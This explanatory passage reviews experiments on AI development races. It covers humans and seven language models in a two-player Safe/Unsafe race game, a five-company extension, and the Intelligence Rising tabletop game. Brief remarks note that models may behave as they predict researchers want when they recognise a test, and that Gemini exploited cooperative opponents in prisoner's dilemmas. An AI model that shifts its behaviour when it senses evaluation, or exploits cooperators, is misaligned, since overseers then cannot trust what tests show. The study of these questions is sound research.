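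The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate reverses, and players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

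Domingos and Han present these results as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal. Fear of falling behind may well drive real developers, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

### What a small online race can show

The prize was worth £2, on top of a £2 fee for taking part. Playing Unsafe against a Safe rival earned an extra 1.4 points, worth less than 3 pence, so curiosity or boredom may have influenced people's choices. AI developers have far more at stake, such as a company or a career, and far longer to think, so they may follow their incentives more closely than these players did.

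The experimenters also set the payoffs. They made Unsafe development 50 percent faster and had it pay more in every round, so the results can't show whether skipping safety work really brings such advantages. But a model that predicts a sudden switch from Unsafe to Safe was a poor description of how people behaved under these incentives. This gives policymakers a reason to doubt that developers will become careful just because the danger passes some calculated threshold.

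The race had only two players, and each could lose only its own winnings. Other experiments have studied a risk shared by a whole group. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. Over ten rounds, the group had to pay 120 units into a common pot. If it fell short, each member had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had left. Each member would keep 20 units if all paid an equal share, but only 4 on average if nobody paid. Unlike an AI race, this game has no prize for being first.

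### Seven language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares 340 of the human players with seven language models: two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. Each model raced against a copy of itself and contributed 60 player records. The first column of figures below covers the first five rounds. The other columns cover the three levels of maximum risk and include only the models with published figures for them. The human figures by risk level again start from the second round.

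| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
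| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

The Gemini models played Safe more often as the danger rose, while the two GPT models hardly reacted. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply. It played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the danger was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. It played Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, which implies that it also nearly always played Safe when the danger was 60 percent.

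In the earlier table of expected points, those choices give the two players their highest combined score at every level. Two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe players at 10 percent, and much worse at 60 and 90 percent. But a player can reach the good equilibrium of a stag hunt more easily against a copy of itself, and these races don't show what Opus 5 would do against a rival that starts out Unsafe.

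People also varied more than any one model. A clustering program found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds, and the human players showed all eleven. Two of the patterns covered every record from Opus 5 and 93 percent of those from Sonnet 5. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Sonnet 5. The gap between the players was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk was the best for two of the Gemini models. A model can therefore match the human average, as GPT-5.4-nano nearly does, and still respond to the race differently from people.

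Some of these differences resemble earlier results. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. The description of OpenAI's models would fit GPT-5-nano in the race game, but not GPT-5.4-nano.

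### Do the models understand the game?

A model can give a valid answer in every round without keeping track of the race. The researchers tested this on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't among the seven whose behaviour the paper compares. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent and got expected payoffs right only 17 percent. More capable models would probably do much better.

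The wording of a prompt can affect a model's choices more than the game itself does. When the prompt gave a model a personality, switching from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B's share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third when the same race was told as different stories. The word "Unsafe" may also make a model less likely to choose that option if its training has taught it to avoid unsafe behaviour.

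The models may also have been trained on papers about this race, which have been public since 2019 and use the same speeds and costs. A model that recognises the game could repeat an answer it associates with the game, or behave as it predicts researchers want. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models respond to particular prompts than of how a company would behave, or even of how the same models would act when advising one.

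### From two companies to five

*Humans Are More Diverse* takes its N-player rule from the evolutionary model. Under this rule, when k of N companies play Safe, each Safe company gets 4/(k + 1.5(N − k)) − 1 and each Unsafe company gets 1.5 × 4/(k + 1.5(N − k)).

With two companies, this reproduces the original table. Two Safe companies get 4/2 − 1 = 1.0 each. If only one is Safe, it gets 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 and its rival gets 6/2.5 = 2.4. Two Unsafe companies get 6/3 = 2.0 each. One caption in the paper leaves out the factor of 1.5 for Unsafe companies, which would give 1.6 and 1.33 instead of 2.4 and 2.0, but the equations in the text are right.

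The next table shows how payoffs per round fall as companies join, because the market stays the same size. It also gives the maximum risk above which all-Safe is an equilibrium, calculated as before for companies that are always Safe or always Unsafe. The last two columns give the models' Unsafe choices, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Companies | All Safe | All Unsafe | All-Safe is an equilibrium above | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
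| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.52 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.69 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

With three or more companies, all-Unsafe is an equilibrium at any maximum risk below 100 percent, because a company that plays Safe alone earns nothing from the rounds or loses money. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, all-Safe is an equilibrium for two companies but not for three. Based on the payoffs, Unsafe play should become more common as companies join, especially when the third one does.

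The models show no such steady rise between three and five companies. GPT-5.4-nano did play Unsafe much more often with three companies than in its separate two-company races, where it played Unsafe about 55 percent of the time on average. But the increase was also large at a maximum risk of 10 percent, where all-Safe isn't an equilibrium even for two companies. The researchers don't treat the two sets of races as a matched comparison, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

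GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33 percent when it was last, as we would expect if falling behind makes players choose Unsafe more often. When it was given a risk-seeking personality, the pattern reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. This is probably because companies that often play Unsafe get ahead, so the leaders include more of them. A similar selection effect could distort the human data.

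These larger races used only two small OpenAI models, with ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies. The 180 races are too few, and cover too few models, to settle whether extra competitors make players more reckless. No group of more than two people has played this race.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising gives players much more freedom. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually has four teams, two playing the United States and China and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

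Each turn, a team divides its research capacity among AI projects, including safety projects, and takes up to two actions of its own invention. It might recruit a rival's researchers, propose a treaty or steal secrets, and it can hide its choices from the other teams. The goal is usually to be first to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

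Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the companies generally raced each other, and almost always did when all research was public. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally or tried to get others to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such an AI the option to delay over safety concerns, and no team took it.

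Cooperation usually needed a government to impose it, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Players agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one with significant research capacity defected. The best outcomes came from teams that recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. It also helped if China and the United States promised to respect each other's independence whichever of them won.

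Pausing earlier in the game, before anyone could build the most advanced AI, often prevented a catastrophe. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms too far above the safety threshold may keep racing even when the danger is high.

### Who decides how a game ends?

The facilitator decides whether an invented action succeeds, often with the help of dice. Dice also determine whether the final AI is safe. Several teams often finish in the same turn. Each then rolls separately, and the game ends badly if any of them fails. If each team's AI had an 80 percent chance of being safe, two teams would avoid disaster 64 percent of the time and three only 51 percent. Like Gan's second version, the game assumes that every developer adds its own danger.

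The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper with one colleague. They designed the game so that companies would outpace governments that failed to act early, which built in part of the result from the start. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mostly uses "often" or "generally" instead of counts. Readers therefore can't get a reliable figure from it for how often racing occurs.

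The players' choices are also hard to generalize to real companies. A team about to deploy on the last turn of a long session can win the game without risking any real harm, so its refusal to delay may partly reflect a wish to finish the game. But many players knew the subject well. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance.

Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and their ideas about other people shaped the story. For example, games often went badly after a Republican replaced a Democrat as US president, but this may reflect how the players imagined a Republican president more than how one would act. The facilitators note that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

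Intelligence Rising is most useful for finding moves that the formal models leave out. None of the race models described earlier allows a laggard to steal the leader's AI or bomb its data centres, but players constantly attempted theft and fairly often attempted attacks. If such moves are realistic, a lead is less secure than in most of the models, and a leader may have less time for safety work than the size of its lead suggests.

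### Nobody tested sharing

Neither race experiment let players pool compute or data, publish discoveries or agree to split the prize, although the rules shared it among tied players. The human players also couldn't talk to each other, and that alone might have changed the results. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against an AI chatbot. Communication was the main influence on whether people cooperated with the AI, and a single chat before the first round was enough to sustain cooperation.

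Players of Intelligence Rising could share almost anything, and some published their research, coordinated safety work, set up joint organisations or combined their cyber defences. But no one varied these arrangements systematically or measured their effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that public research almost always led to a race, which is closer to Bostrom's worry about openness than to Gan's result that full publication slows the labs down. This is weak evidence, though, because they don't report how often a race emerged when research stayed secret.

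The missing test would be easy to add to the two-player experiment. Both players would get 50 points whoever won, and the other rules would stay the same. A lone Unsafe player's expected payoff would fall from 121.6(1 − p) to 71.6(1 − p). All-Safe would become an equilibrium above a maximum risk of about 0.18 instead of 0.515, and all-Unsafe would stop being one at about 0.19 instead of 0.921. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the game would change from a stag hunt to one in which Safe is the better choice whatever the rival does, at least for players who stick to one option. Nobody has yet checked whether people would respond to this change any more than they responded to the danger.
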